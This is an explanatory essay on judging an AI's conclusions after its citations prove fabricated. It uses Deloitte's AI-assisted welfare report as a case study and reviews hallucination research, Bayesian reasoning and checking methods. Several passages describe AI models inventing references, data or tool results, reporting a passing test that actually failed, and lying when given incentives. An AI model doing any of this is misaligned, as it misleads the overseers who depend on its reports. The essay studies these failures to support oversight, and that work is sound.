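# How to revise trust in an AI's conclusions when its cited evidence turns out to be fabricated

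## What an overseer faces when a cited source turns out to be invented

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often attach references to their answers, and some of those references are to invented books or invented quotations from judges. A *fabricated citation* is a reference, quotation, data set or tool result that a model presents as real but that does not exist. The *overseer* is the person or body that must decide whether to accept the model's work and act on it. An overseer who finds a fabricated citation has lost a reason to believe the model's *conclusion*, the claim or recommendation that the citation supported, but the conclusion may still be true. Deciding how far to lower one's trust in it, and in whatever else the same system has produced, draws on epistemology (the philosophy of knowledge and justified belief), probability theory and an understanding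 of how language models work.

### The Deloitte Australia report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that automatically penalise unemployed people who do not meet their obligations, for instance by pausing their benefits. The department published the report, which cost about A$440,000, in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, then came across a passage crediting Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of constitutional law there, with a book outside her field. According to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025), Rudge had never heard of the book and thought it "sounded preposterous".

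Deloitte cited two nonexistent books under Crawford's name, about a dozen times in total. In *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, Tadros and Karp (2025) also describe a nonexistent report attributed to Björn Regnell of Lund University and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judge. The quotation concerned *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on "robo-debt", an earlier government scheme that raised welfare debts automatically, and was cited to paragraphs 25 and 26. According to the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte report suspected of containing AI invented quote* (2025), the judge's document has no such paragraphs. The document also isn't a judgment, because the case ended in consent orders.

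Deloitte's explanation changed. In August the firm said only that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources", and it supplied replacements, including three real chapters by Crawford. Janina Boughey, who co-wrote two of them, told the Australian Financial Review that the chapters did not support one of the report's statements and gave at best general support to two others. She did not think anyone had read the chapters and based the statements on them.

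Then, in a letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) attributed the errors to AI tools. It said its team had used a model, with the client's consent, to help analyse the software's code. After the review was over, staff had also used ChatGPT and an in-house tool to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case and to "complete and format citations" from a source list. Staff had reviewed the output and caught some of the errors. Deloitte also wrote that it had told the client the cause. In *Urgent response requested*, Tania Rishniw (2025), a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied that nobody had told her department that AI had caused the errors, and asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11.

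Deloitte repaid it and issued a corrected version, in which the firm wrote that the corrections "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations". Rudge disagreed. He told Tadros and Karp that "you cannot trust the recommendations" when the core analysis came from an AI and the firm had not at first disclosed this.

Neither side's position is quite as strong as it sounds. If AI only tidied the footnotes at the end, then the findings came first and don't depend on the invented books. That account is coherent, but it comes from the party with a contract to protect, and it is hard to reconcile with Boughey's reading of the replacement sources. Rudge read the corrected version the same way. He pointed out in The Guardian's *Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government after using AI* (2025) that Deloitte had replaced one fake reference with five or more real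 ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had never been based on any particular source. But the "core analysis" he objected to was the code analysis, and the errors he and the newspapers reported were in the legal and academic references, so they are at most indirect evidence about the code analysis.

Rudge also told the Guardian that he hesitated to call the whole report illegitimate, because its conclusions agreed with much other evidence. The Commonwealth ombudsman, for example, had already found that hundreds of payment suspensions were unlawful. His hesitation is compatible with "you cannot trust the recommendations", because a person can think that a report gives no good grounds for its recommendations and still believe, from other evidence, that they are probably right.

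### Conclusion, reasoning and other outputs

Deloitte and Rudge were largely answering different questions. Deloitte's assurance was about whether its findings were still correct, while Rudge's complaint was about whether the firm's reasoning process deserved any confidence. The Department of Finance asked about Deloitte's other work. According to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), the department wrote to every federal agency that had engaged Deloitte in the past year, and asked the firm how it knew that similar problems did not "remain undetected elsewhere".

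An overseer needs different evidence to judge whether a report's conclusions are true, how it was produced, and whether other reports from the same source are sound. Someone can test the welfare software to learn whether it has the defects Deloitte described, and the footnotes hardly matter for that. To learn how Deloitte's team worked, the overseer needs drafts, prompts and source lists. To learn whether last year's report for another agency is sound, someone has to check that report.

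When citations turn out to be invented, firms tend to address only whether the conclusion still holds. Deloitte wrote a C$1.6 million health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador that contained invented citations, and both the firm and the government acknowledged the errors but stood by the plan (Canadian Accountant, 2026). *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a similar case in Western Australia in October 2026, involving a A$166,000 study of merging three universities. Critics found made-up references, which Deloitte called minor errors. Guardian Australia then found wrong sums in the appendix, including a total of A$399 million for two costs that add up to A$659 million. The state government passed on an assurance that the errors didn't change the modelling or the findings.

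A person rather than a model may well have made the addition error, and one case doesn't establish a pattern. Still, the fake references were a good reason to check the arithmetic.

An assurance of this kind is only as reliable as the re-examination behind it. For the federal report, Deloitte ran what it called a comprehensive independent review under its own chief risk officer. The corrected version dates from September 2025. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page, the department replaced that version in February 2026 to make further corrections.

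The case holds lessons about both the models and the people who used them. The false references came from tools running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken. People chose to have those tools complete footnotes, missed some of the errors and were slow to admit the cause. In a letter of apology from its chief executive, Deloitte (2025) accepted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processts". The case is therefore poor evidence of how often current models invent references, but rather good evidence of what happens when nobody looks the references up.

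### How a citation can fail

"Fake reference" covers several different faults, and the Deloitte report had most of them.

| Kind of failure | What a check finds | Example from the Deloitte report |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent source | Nobody ever wrote the work | Two books under Lisa Burton Crawford's name |
| Wrong attribution | The work or passage is real, but the title, author, number or page is wrong | A quotation with a reference to paragraph 30 of the *Amato* orders that comes from paragraph 9 |
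| Real source that does not support the claim | The work exists but does not say what the citation implies | An article on social security by Terry Carney, offered in support of a point about software architecture |
| Invented quotation | The author or court is real but never wrote the words | The passage under the judge's name in *Amato* |
| Invented data or tool result | The measurement, data set or program run never happened | None reported |

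Nonexistent sources, invented quotations and invented data are all fabricated citations, as defined above. An *unsupporting citation* refers to a real source that does not say what it is cited for, and is usually harder to catch. A library catalogue is enough to show that a book doesn't exist, but it took a co-author of the replacement chapters to point out how little they supported.

Wrong attribution is often a clerical slip, and then it is enough to correct the reference. But it can be hard to distinguish from the other kinds of citation error. In three places Deloitte gave *Amato* a case number that belongs to an unrelated migration case. On a charitable reading, Deloitte cited a real case with the wrong number, but a reader who looks up that number will find a real judgment with no bearing on the claim.

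Deloitte got the Carney article's title wrong and used the article to justify a recommendation about modular system design. The journalist's enquiry that Rishniw forwarded to Deloitte objected that the article argues *against* excessive conditions on welfare payments, as though this contradicted the report. On that description, the article seems more irrelevant to the recommendation than opposed to it, since someone can dislike strict welfare conditions and still favour modular software. The difference matters to an overseer because an irrelevant source leaves a claim without support, while one that argues the opposite is a reason to think the claim false.

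Invented data and tool results deserve more concern than their empty cell in the table suggests. A reader can often judge a legal argument without its footnote, but when a model reports a passing result from a test it never ran, the reader usually has nothing else to judge.

### Why language models produce references that do not exist

The most useful general account is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. It treats hallucinations, the field's term for plausible falsehoods, as ordinary statistical errors with two causes.

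One source is pretraining, the stage in which a model learns the patterns of an enormous body of text. Some facts follow patterns, such as spelling. Others are arbitrary, such as a stranger's birthday: no amount of skill with language will yield the date to a model that has not seen it, or has seen it once. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing the task of producing valid statements with the easier task of sorting valid statements from errors. In the simplest version of their result,

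err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term err is the share of a model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the same model's error rate when it classifies statements as valid or invalid. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible wrong ones. δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the training text, and it is normally small at this stage. Where the facts are arbitrary, the model classifies badly, so its output must contain many errors. Under a rule of thumb from a related result, if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

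The other source is post-training, which turns the raw model into an assistant. Most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero, so training a model to score well on these tests teaches it to guess.

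Kalai and colleagues give an example that is close to an invented reference, though they do not single out references. They asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each produced a fluent title with a university and a year, but all three titles and years were wrong.

References are likely to be especially prone to this because their form is highly regular and their content is close to arbitrary. A legal citation has an author, a title, a publisher, a year and a page range, and a model trained on thousands of them can fill every slot with something suitable. The fake Crawford books had a real author, a named publisher, exact page numbers, and titles resembling those of blog posts she had written. Precise detail in a reference is therefore no sign that the work exists. Tools that look up each reference can avoid much of the problem,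 though Kalai and colleagues maintain that their analysis also applies to systems with search.

This account applies whether or not the statement next to the reference is true, because a model can attach an invented book to a true claim as easily as to a false one.

### How much the discovery should count

Probability theory has a standard way to express this. The *likelihood ratio* of a finding is how probable the finding is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim and a ratio below 1 counts against it. A ratio of exactly 1 means the finding is no evidence either way. The odds form of Bayes' rule then gives the size of the change:

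odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

In symbols, with H for the claim and E for the finding:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

Suppose an overseer is unsure whether a piece of welfare software wrongly suspends payments, and starts at even odds, 1 to 1. A model concludes that it does and cites an audit that found the fault. If auditors who test such software report a fault 80 per cent of the time when there is one and 20 per cent of the time when there isn't, the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. The odds rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent.

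Now the audit turns out not to exist. No auditor tested anything, so the overseer never had that evidence and has to remove the factor of 4, which returns the odds to 1 to 1. The probability falls from 80 per cent back to its starting point of 50. So far the overseer has learned nothing bad about the claim, although the fall can feel that way.

The invention is also evidence about whether the fault is real. As a made-up example, suppose the probability of a fault is 50 per cent before counting the invention. Suppose also that the model invents an audit in 30 per cent of cases where the fault is real and in 45 per cent of cases where it isn't, perhaps because real faults more often leave real documents to cite. The likelihood ratio is 30/45, or two thirds, so the odds drop from even to 2 to 3, a probability of 40 per cent. If the model invents audits equally often either way, the ratio is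 1 and the probability stays at 50 per cent. The change depends on how far the two rates differ, which an overseer will seldom know well.

### Undercutting and rebutting defeaters

Philosophers draw much the same distinction without numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains that John Pollock started from an idea of Roderick Chisholm's and built a theory of how reasons lose their force. The theory begins with *prima facie* reasons, which create a presumption in favour of a conclusion that later information, called a defeater, can overturn. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, distinguishes two kinds of defeater. If P is a prima facie reason for Q, a *rebutting defeater* is a reason to deny Q. An *undercutting defeater* is a reason to doubt the connection between P and Q, which means doubting that P would be true only if Q were.

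Pollock's example is an object that looks red, which gives an observer a reason to believe that it is red. The observer then learns that red lights are shining on it, and that red lights can make things look red when they are not. The observer can no longer reasonably infer from how the object looks that it is red. But the observer has no reason to think it is some other colour, because, as Pollock remarks in a later paper, red objects look red in red light too.

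An invented reference works mainly like the red light. When a report cites a scholar's book for a claim, the citation is a prima facie reason to believe the claim. Learning that the book doesn't exist removes that reason but doesn't show that the claim is false, since true claims get fake references too. A test showing that the software works correctly would be a rebutting defeater for a claim that it is faulty. So would a real article that argued the opposite of what the report cited it for. Defeat can also be partial. McGrath, in *Undercutting Defeat*, counts a reduction in support as defeat, as well as its complete loss.

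In the worked example, undercutting removes the factor of 4, while a rebutting defeater would add a new factor below 1. The match is loose, because Pollock's 1994 paper classed steps of reasoning as defeated or undefeated and did not weigh them by degrees. Unlike the single calculation, the paper also covers cases where several arguments reach the same conclusion. It draws reasoning as a graph with a separate node for each argument. When one node is defeated, everything inferred from it falls as well, but a second argument for the same conclusion has its own node and survives. This is why Rudge could reject Deloitte's grounds and still think its conclusions were probably right, because other investigations had reached them by a different route.

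When a cited source turns out to be invented and the model has given no other argument, the overseer has only the model's *say-so*, the fact that it asserts the conclusion. Philosophers call any telling on which a hearer may base a belief *testimony*, and they disagree about when a hearer may believe it without independent grounds for trusting the source.

An invented reference is also *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about how well a person or system has judged the evidence. An overseer who finds that Crawford never wrote a certain book learns nothing about welfare software, but does learn that whoever signed off the footnote had not looked for the book, and may reasonably wonder what else went unread. This is most of what makes Rudge's objection persuasive, though philosophers disagree about how far such evidence should change a belief about the software itself.

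## Finding out what went wrong with the citation

An overseer usually starts out knowing only that somebody looked up a reference and didn't find it. This could mean that a model invented the book, that a typist garbled the title or that the catalogue has a gap. It is worth finding out which before revising any belief about the conclusion. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, and many cases are settled after one or two of them.

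### Searching for the source

The overseer can start with the exact reference. If it includes a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for an article, the overseer can open it and compare the work that appears with the work described. A working identifier can still lead to the wrong work. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, found that one model gave the exact title of a real cardiovascular study with the database number of an orthodontics paper.

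The next step is to search for the title in more than one database. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a test of reference-checking tools, points out that each of the big scholarly indexes covers only part of the literature, so a real paper is routinely missing from one of them. A complete list of what the supposed publisher issued is better evidence, where one exists. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) could not find a cited conference paper called "Heimdallr" in any index, so they went through the full proceedings of the 2021 conference named in the reference and confirmed that it wasn't there. The *Amato* quotation in the Deloitte report failed the same kind of decisive check.

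A dead web link needs a different test. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) searched the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, for every dead link. An archived copy shows that the page existed and has since gone offline. The lack of a copy suggests that the address never existed but doesn't prove it, because the archive doesn't cover the whole web.

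If the exact search fails, the overseer should look for a near match, using the first author and year, a distinctive phrase from the title, or the journal's contents page. Xu and colleagues traced one reference that no index listed to a real paper by the same two authors at the same conference, under a much longer title that spelled out the abbreviations. An automatic checker run by ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, flagged papers with non-English titles because the citing authors had translated them (ICLR, 2026). Co-authors are also often wrong. When a model in the 26-model test identified a real paper, it got the author list right only 52 per cent of the time, and in the other cases it had typically named the first author correctly and invented the rest. The overseer can still read the real paper behind a defective reference like that.

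*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, counts a reference as invented only if repeated manual searches fail to find it and it contains verifiably false details. A missing author or venue is not enough. This deliberately strict rule is sensible for accusing somebody, but an overseer who only has to decide whether to rely on the claim can stop investigating sooner, because a source that nobody can find gives the claim no support, whatever caused the error.

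### Reading the source and the logs

Finding the source only shows that it exists. Somebody still has to read it and note whether it supports the claim, supports a weaker version, doesn't address it or contradicts it. No lookup tool does this, and studies of fabrication mostly leave it out. Kim and colleagues checked only bibliographic details, and Topaz and colleagues did not judge whether the real papers supported the passages. The fabrication rates in this literature therefore don't count real sources that fail to support the claim, so the total share of faulty citations must be higher.

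If a model produced the text, the next step is to check the records of its searches and tool use. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), OpenAI's and Google's programming interfaces returned the search queries and the addresses of the sources, while Anthropic's returned the addresses without the queries. If the cited work is among the pages the model retrieved, the model probably misdescribed a real source. If the model didn't search, the reference came from its memory, where invention is most common. The worst case is that the model searched for the work, found nothing and cited it anyway.

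An overseer without logs can check whether dead links have archived copies, which gives a hint about whether the AI retrieved the pages or made up the addresses. In the study by Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, about two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent (a system that searches the web in many steps and writes a long report) led to pages that had once existed, as one would expect if the system retrieved pages from a slightly outdated index. None of the dead links from four of OpenAI's simpler search models had an archived copy, which looks more like the models made up the addresses while writing. But those four models produced only about a hundred dead links in total, so this evidence is weak.

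For data and tool results, the log matters most because there is no published source to look up. The overseer can search it for the command, file or query that the model reports having used and compare the recorded output with the reported one. Giving this job to another model is risky. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, used models to plant errors in real logs of AI agents at work: premises with no basis, made-up tool names or settings, and misreadings of what a tool had returned. They then asked fourteen models which logs were faulty. The best accuracy was 72 per cent in English and 65 per cent in Chinese, even with half marks for answering "uncertain". The earliest invented step deserves the closest look, since later steps may depend on it.

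### How the reference got into the text

The last check is to ask whoever prepared the document where the reference came from. Strange references often appear because someone asked for references, though people tend to assume the model added them unprompted. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gave ten models the same topics with and without a request for references. A parser found no formal citations in 3,030 replies to prompts that did not ask for any. Search products that attach links by default behave differently, but with a plain chatbot somebody probably asked for references, and it helps to know how they worded the request.

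Some false references come from people and ordinary software, with no language model involved. Xu and colleagues found a wrong title for a well-known paper, "AugMix", in 16 separate conference papers. They concluded that the error probably came from OpenReview, a site that hosts conference submissions, whose "cite" button returned the wrong title. In their survey of 94 researchers, 41.5 per cent of authors admitted pasting in reference data without checking it.

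Language models also introduce errors into real references when people use them for formatting. Rao and Callison-Burch gave three models, all with web search switched on, the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a reference entry in BibTeX, a standard format. The models got 83.6 per cent of the fields right, but only 50.9 per cent of the entries were entirely correct. In some entries, only one field was wrong, such as a page number. In others, the author, title and venue were all wrong because the model had substituted a different entry.

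This bears on Deloitte's explanation that staff had used AI tools to "complete and format citations" from a source list. A real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title looks like an ordinary formatting error. Two books that Lisa Burton Crawford never wrote are harder to explain that way, though AI tools do sometimes replace a whole reference. Asking a tool to complete citations is also riskier than asking it to format them, because it has to supply whatever is missing. The source list would go a long way towards settling the matter, because it would show whether a real work was listed where an invented book later appeared.

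### How often models invent references

How strongly a failed search suggests that a citation was fabricated depends partly on how often AIs fabricate citations. Published rates range from 3 per cent to 98 per cent, but the tests differ so much that the rates are hard to compare.

| Study | What the models had to do | What counted as invented | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | List 10, 20 or 30 computer science references on a topic | No close match for the title in databases or on the web | 14.2–94.9% (13 models) |
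| Naser | List references in one of four academic fields | Poor match on title, authors and year in three databases | 11.4–56.8% (10 models) |
| Topaz and colleagues | Supply the missing reference in a biomedical passage, without web search | Title not found in four indexes | 10.2–98.4% (26 models) |
| Rao and colleagues | Answer research questions with web search, giving links | Dead link with no archived copy | 3.0–13.3% (10 models and agents) |

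Xu and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They extracted about 332,000 references from 13 models' replies across 40 areas of computer science, and half were invalid. A DeepSeek model had the lowest share of invalid references and Tencent's Hunyuan the highest. The share was 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 51 per cent for GPT-5. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

The September 2026 test by Topaz and colleagues is more recent and closer to how people write. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it. In 50 of the passages, the removed reference was itself fabricated. Of the 24,518 responses, 55 per cent were invented references. The figure was 35 per cent for the five models released in 2026, so newer models do better, but the study covers no model released after May 2026.

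The choice of model explains only part of the spread, since the same model's fabrication rate varies between studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated 59 per cent of its references when Xu and colleagues asked it for lists. When Rao and colleagues had it answer questions with web search, it fabricated under 5 per cent of its links, but this rose to 13 per cent when it ran as a deep research agent. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 14 per cent in Xu and colleagues' study and 29 per cent in Naser's, though the tasks look similar.

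Web search is probably the largest factor, because a model that copies an address from a page it has just retrieved has much less to invent. Xu and colleagues saw no consistent benefit when they turned on a search option in some runs, but they used a third-party service and note that the option may not have activated the vendors' full tools. The rates also depend on what is counted. Rao and colleagues counted links, and a live link to an irrelevant page passes their test, so their low rates do not mean that more than 90 per cent of the citations were good.

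Deep research agents have a worse reputation than this evidence supports. The two agents that Rao and colleagues tested invented 10.7 per cent of their links overall, compared with 4.8 per cent for the simpler search models. But nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's agent, which invented 13.3 per cent of its links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5 per cent, among the lowest rates in the study.

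Refusals can lower a model's overall fabrication rate. In the biomedical test, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, with invented references in 10.2 per cent of all responses, but it declined to give a reference 52 per cent of the time. Of the references it did give, 21 per cent were invented, compared with 13 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever declined. A reader deciding how far to trust a reference already on the page should use the rate among references given, and Sonnet did better by that measure.

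Fabrication rates also vary widely with the subject and date of the literature. In the test by Xu and colleagues, average rates ranged from 29 per cent for research on language processing to 80 per cent for digital libraries, and from 28 per cent for references dated 2000 to 99 per cent for those dated 2025. Naser found that all ten models produced more fabricated references when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" work than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" work. This fits the account by Kalai and colleagues, since a famous paper appears in thousands of reference lists and last year's paper in few or none.

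Software can remove most dead links before anyone sees them. When Rao and colleagues let three models call a link checker and revise their answers, the share of dead links fell from between 5 and 16 per cent to under 1 per cent. An overseer therefore needs to know about the whole product, including any such tool, before applying a study's rate to it.

### What a failed lookup is worth

Suppose a lookup tool fails to find 2 per cent of real references and never finds an invented one. The likelihood ratio of a failed lookup is then 100/2, or 50. Even with a ratio that high, the probability that a reference is invented after a failed lookup also depends on the share of references that were invented to begin with.

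If a source invents 10 per cent of its references, 1,000 references will include 100 invented ones and 900 real ones. The tool flags all 100 invented references and 18 of the real ones, so a flagged reference is about 85 per cent likely to be invented (100 of 118). If a source invents only 0.4 per cent, 10,000 references will include 40 invented ones and 9,960 real ones. The tool flags all 40 invented references and about 199 of the real ones, so a flagged reference is only about 17 per cent likely to be invented (40 of 239).

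In general, if b is the share of references that are inventions, d the share of inventions that the tool flags and f the share of real references that it flags by mistake, then

P(invented | flag) = d·b / [d·b + f·(1 − b)]

Both starting points are realistic. Ten per cent is near the bottom of the range for models that write references without search. The lower figure is close to the rate for arXiv preprints in 2025, which *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, an audit of published papers, put at 0.39 per cent (quoted in Badalova and Mayr, 2026, *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*). So the same failed lookup should worry an overseer much more when the reference comes from a chatbot's draft than from a careful author's manuscript.

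Real data resemble the two cases. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model extracted 264 citations from court judgments, and human annotators found that 31 of them (12 per cent) were not genuine. An automatic filter flagged 36 citations and was right about 29 of them (81 per cent). Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million citations from published conference papers, and nearly all the citations were real. Their software flagged 2,530 after several rounds of searching. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking these by hand and found that 51 per cent were valid references, 19 per cent pointed to websites and other non-academic sources, and 29 per cent were invalid.

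Many tools raise far more false alarms than the 2 per cent in the example. Badalova and Mayr ran five free checkers on 104 references they had verified by hand, of which 71 were sound. The tools wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the sound ones. Some of these errors had mundane causes, such as software misreading the reference list in a PDF. In a larger test by Kim and colleagues, false-alarm rates ranged from 4 to 70 per cent. They calculate that if 2 per cent of references are fabricated, only about 16 per cent of the flags from the best independent checker would be right. That checker also missed more than half of the fabricated references.

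A tool that catches most fabricated references can also wrongly flag real ones. The tool described in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) caught 94 of 100 known fabrications, but the test set contained no real references, so the test couldn't measure how often the tool wrongly flags them.

Language models have become more reasonable to use as checkers. When Xu and colleagues asked their 13 models to sort 100 references into valid and invalid, average accuracy was 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model tested by Kim and colleagues, caught 91 per cent of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the good ones. Database access did not automatically help. With up to five lookups per reference, GPT-5.1 caught 97 per cent of the faulty ones but flagged 48 per cent of the good ones, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one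 database returned no match. Without lookups, it wrongly flagged 41 per cent of the real papers in the main test and 76 per cent of real papers from 2024 and 2025. Models are more likely to invent recent references and also more likely to reject real recent ones, so an overseer can infer little from a flagged reference's recent date alone.

The easiest remedy is a second, better search. If a person searching by hand finds nine in ten of the real works among the 239 flags in the example, that clears about 179 of the 199 false alarms and leaves 40 inventions among some 60 references. The probability that a reference still flagged is invented is then about 67 per cent, up from 17. The conferences that reject papers over invented references do something like this. At ICLR, at least three people reviewed each flagged paper, and authors could appeal. ACL, the main conference on language processing,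 had human experts confirm every flag before it rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted in 2026.

There is also no agreed definition of an invented reference. Definitions differ on whether to count a real paper cited with the wrong conference, and Kim and colleagues found that this choice changes which checker performs best. An overseer who receives a count of "hallucinated citations" from a tool should find out what the tool counts before reacting to the number.

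### Whether the model knew

Once an overseer is satisfied that a model invented the source, the next step is to determine whether it was a mistake or something closer to a lie. *Confabulation* means producing a false detail without any internal sign that it is false. A knowing falsehood would be more alarming, because it would cast doubt on much else that the system reports. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) warns that people often confuse the two, and uses "lying" only for false answers that a model gives under some incentive when it knows the truth. Its experiments used system prompts that told models to mislead, or gave them a reason to, for example by casting them as salespeople, so they provide little evidence about invented references in ordinary research answers.

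"Knows" needs a testable definition. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a knowing falsehood as a statement the model asserts while believing it to be false, and accepts three kinds of evidence about what the model believes. The model's context may clearly show the truth, as when a tool has just returned it. The model may reliably state the truth once researchers remove the pressure or incentive to say otherwise. Or the model's training may have required it to learn the fact. Under this definition, the model's intentions don't matter, and a knowing falsehood can be true if the model was wrong about the facts.

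The idea that models might recognise their own invented references goes back at least to *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, 2023). Without consulting an outside source, one asks the model several times who wrote the book it has just cited. Models of that period, including GPT-4, often recalled the authors correctly when the reference was real, but often gave a different list each time when it was invented. Agrawal concludes that in this sense a model can be said to "know" when it is inventing.

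That sense is rather weak, because inconsistent answers show that the model has no stable information about the book, as we would expect if it were confabulating, but not that anything marked the title as false when the model wrote it. Checking for consistency has still worked reasonably well as a practical filter. In Naser's audit, references that a model repeated in at least two runs of the same prompt were real 89 per cent of the time, and those that three or more models gave independently were real 96 per cent of the time. But the references that get repeated are mostly to famous works, so a real but obscure source will often fail the test.

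Later researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict whether its answer is wrong. Probes are usually scored by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.85 on trivia questions with one small model. It also describes cases in which the internal activity pointed to the right answer while the model kept giving a wrong one, which is the most suggestive result for anyone who suspects that models knowingly state falsehoods. However, the probes did not carry over to tasks that call for different skills, and Orgad and colleagues conclude that there is no universal signal of truth.

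In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) applied the method to references, mainly in one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained a separate probe to detect errors in each part of a reference, such as the author names. The probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the parts they were trained on, but only between 0.46 and 0.59 on other parts, which is close to guessing. The activity the probes read seems to help cause the errors. Switching off the 224 neurons they had linked to title errors raised the share of correct titles from 76 to 83 per cent, while switching off random neurons lowered it to 60 per cent.

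A probe that detected fabrication in the author field did not transfer to the title. This fits better with the model having several separate signals of unreliability than one general representation of "this reference is made up". The probe may, for example, have detected only that a name was unfamiliar. The evidence is limited because most of it comes from a single model and from simple probes, which might miss a more complicated common signal. An overseer also cannot run a probe on a commercial model without access to its internal activity.

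Models' answers also provide some evidence of whether they can detect gaps in their knowledge. Qiu and colleagues gave models encyclopedia-style descriptions of things that don't exist, and the stronger models were generally more likely to answer that they were uncertain. Claude Opus 4.8 declined half of the biomedical prompts, stating that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. So some models can detect when they lack knowledge often enough for this to be useful. But one in five of the references that Opus 4.8 did give were fabricated, so either it misses some gaps or it sometimes gives a reference despite detecting one. The refusal figures can't show which explanation is right.

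One way to test whether the model knew the book was fabricated is to remove the pressure to cite it. A prompt that demands ten references pushes a model to produce ten, so the overseer can ask again and explicitly allow gaps. If the model now omits the doubtful book, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model trained to guess when guesses are rewarded will also abstain when they aren't, without ever having represented the book as nonexistent. To meet the standard set by Hollinsworth and colleagues, the model would have to say reliably that the book does not exist. Evidence from training doesn't help either, because hardly any text exists that could teach a model that a particular unheard-of book was never written.

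Asking the model "did you make this up?" is an even weaker test. The model writes a new reply to a question that hints at the answer, so it is likely to apologize whether or not anything in its processing marked the title as false when it wrote the citation.

Logs offer the best chance of finding out what went wrong, though they are more useful for checking claims about data and actions than about books. If a test program returned "failed" and the model reported that it passed, the model had the correct result, and its report counts as a knowing falsehood under the first of Hollinsworth and colleagues' criteria. But the model may have misread the output, which is one of the ordinary agent errors that Qiu and colleagues built into their test. Running the task again with the failure at the top of a short record would help distinguish the two. If the model then reports the failure, it probably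 lost track of it the first time. If it still reports a pass, an innocent mistake is a much less plausible explanation. A reference written from memory usually leaves no such record, and confabulation is the better working assumption, because a model that guesses at plausible details will invent books without knowing that they are invented.

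## Testing whether the conclusion depended on the source

A model can't have read a book that doesn't exist, so a conclusion that cites one must have come from somewhere else: the model's training, other documents in the conversation, the wording of the question, or a guess. The invented book may have influenced the conclusion a great deal or not at all, so an overseer should try to find out how much it did before revising confidence in anything.

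When asked about the welfare software in the earlier example, the model may write "yes, it is faulty" and then add the invented audit because answers of this kind usually have references. The overseer can delete that audit, and the "yes" still has whatever support it had before. But the model may instead begin by writing that an audit found a fault, and reason from there to "yes". A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it, so an audit that never took place can influence the answer and any recommendations that follow.

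Whether or not the fabricated audit influenced the AI's answer, the overseer can no longer count it as a reason to believe that answer. If it had no influence, the answer came from something else, which may be good or bad. If it did influence the answer, the answer may have no other support.

### Having a reason and basing a belief on it

Philosophers distinguish between having a reason for a belief and basing the belief on that reason. For example, a juror might hear a solid alibi but think the defendant innocent only because he has a kind face. The juror has a good reason but doesn't base the belief on it, so the belief won't change if the alibi is later discredited. On a common view, a person bases a belief on a reason when the reason causes the belief or keeps it in place.

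Rudge suspected something similar when Deloitte replaced a fake reference with several real ones. Real references can give a report support it lacked, but they can't show why somebody wrote the claim. Long before language models existed, people also gave reasons they hadn't used to reach their conclusions.

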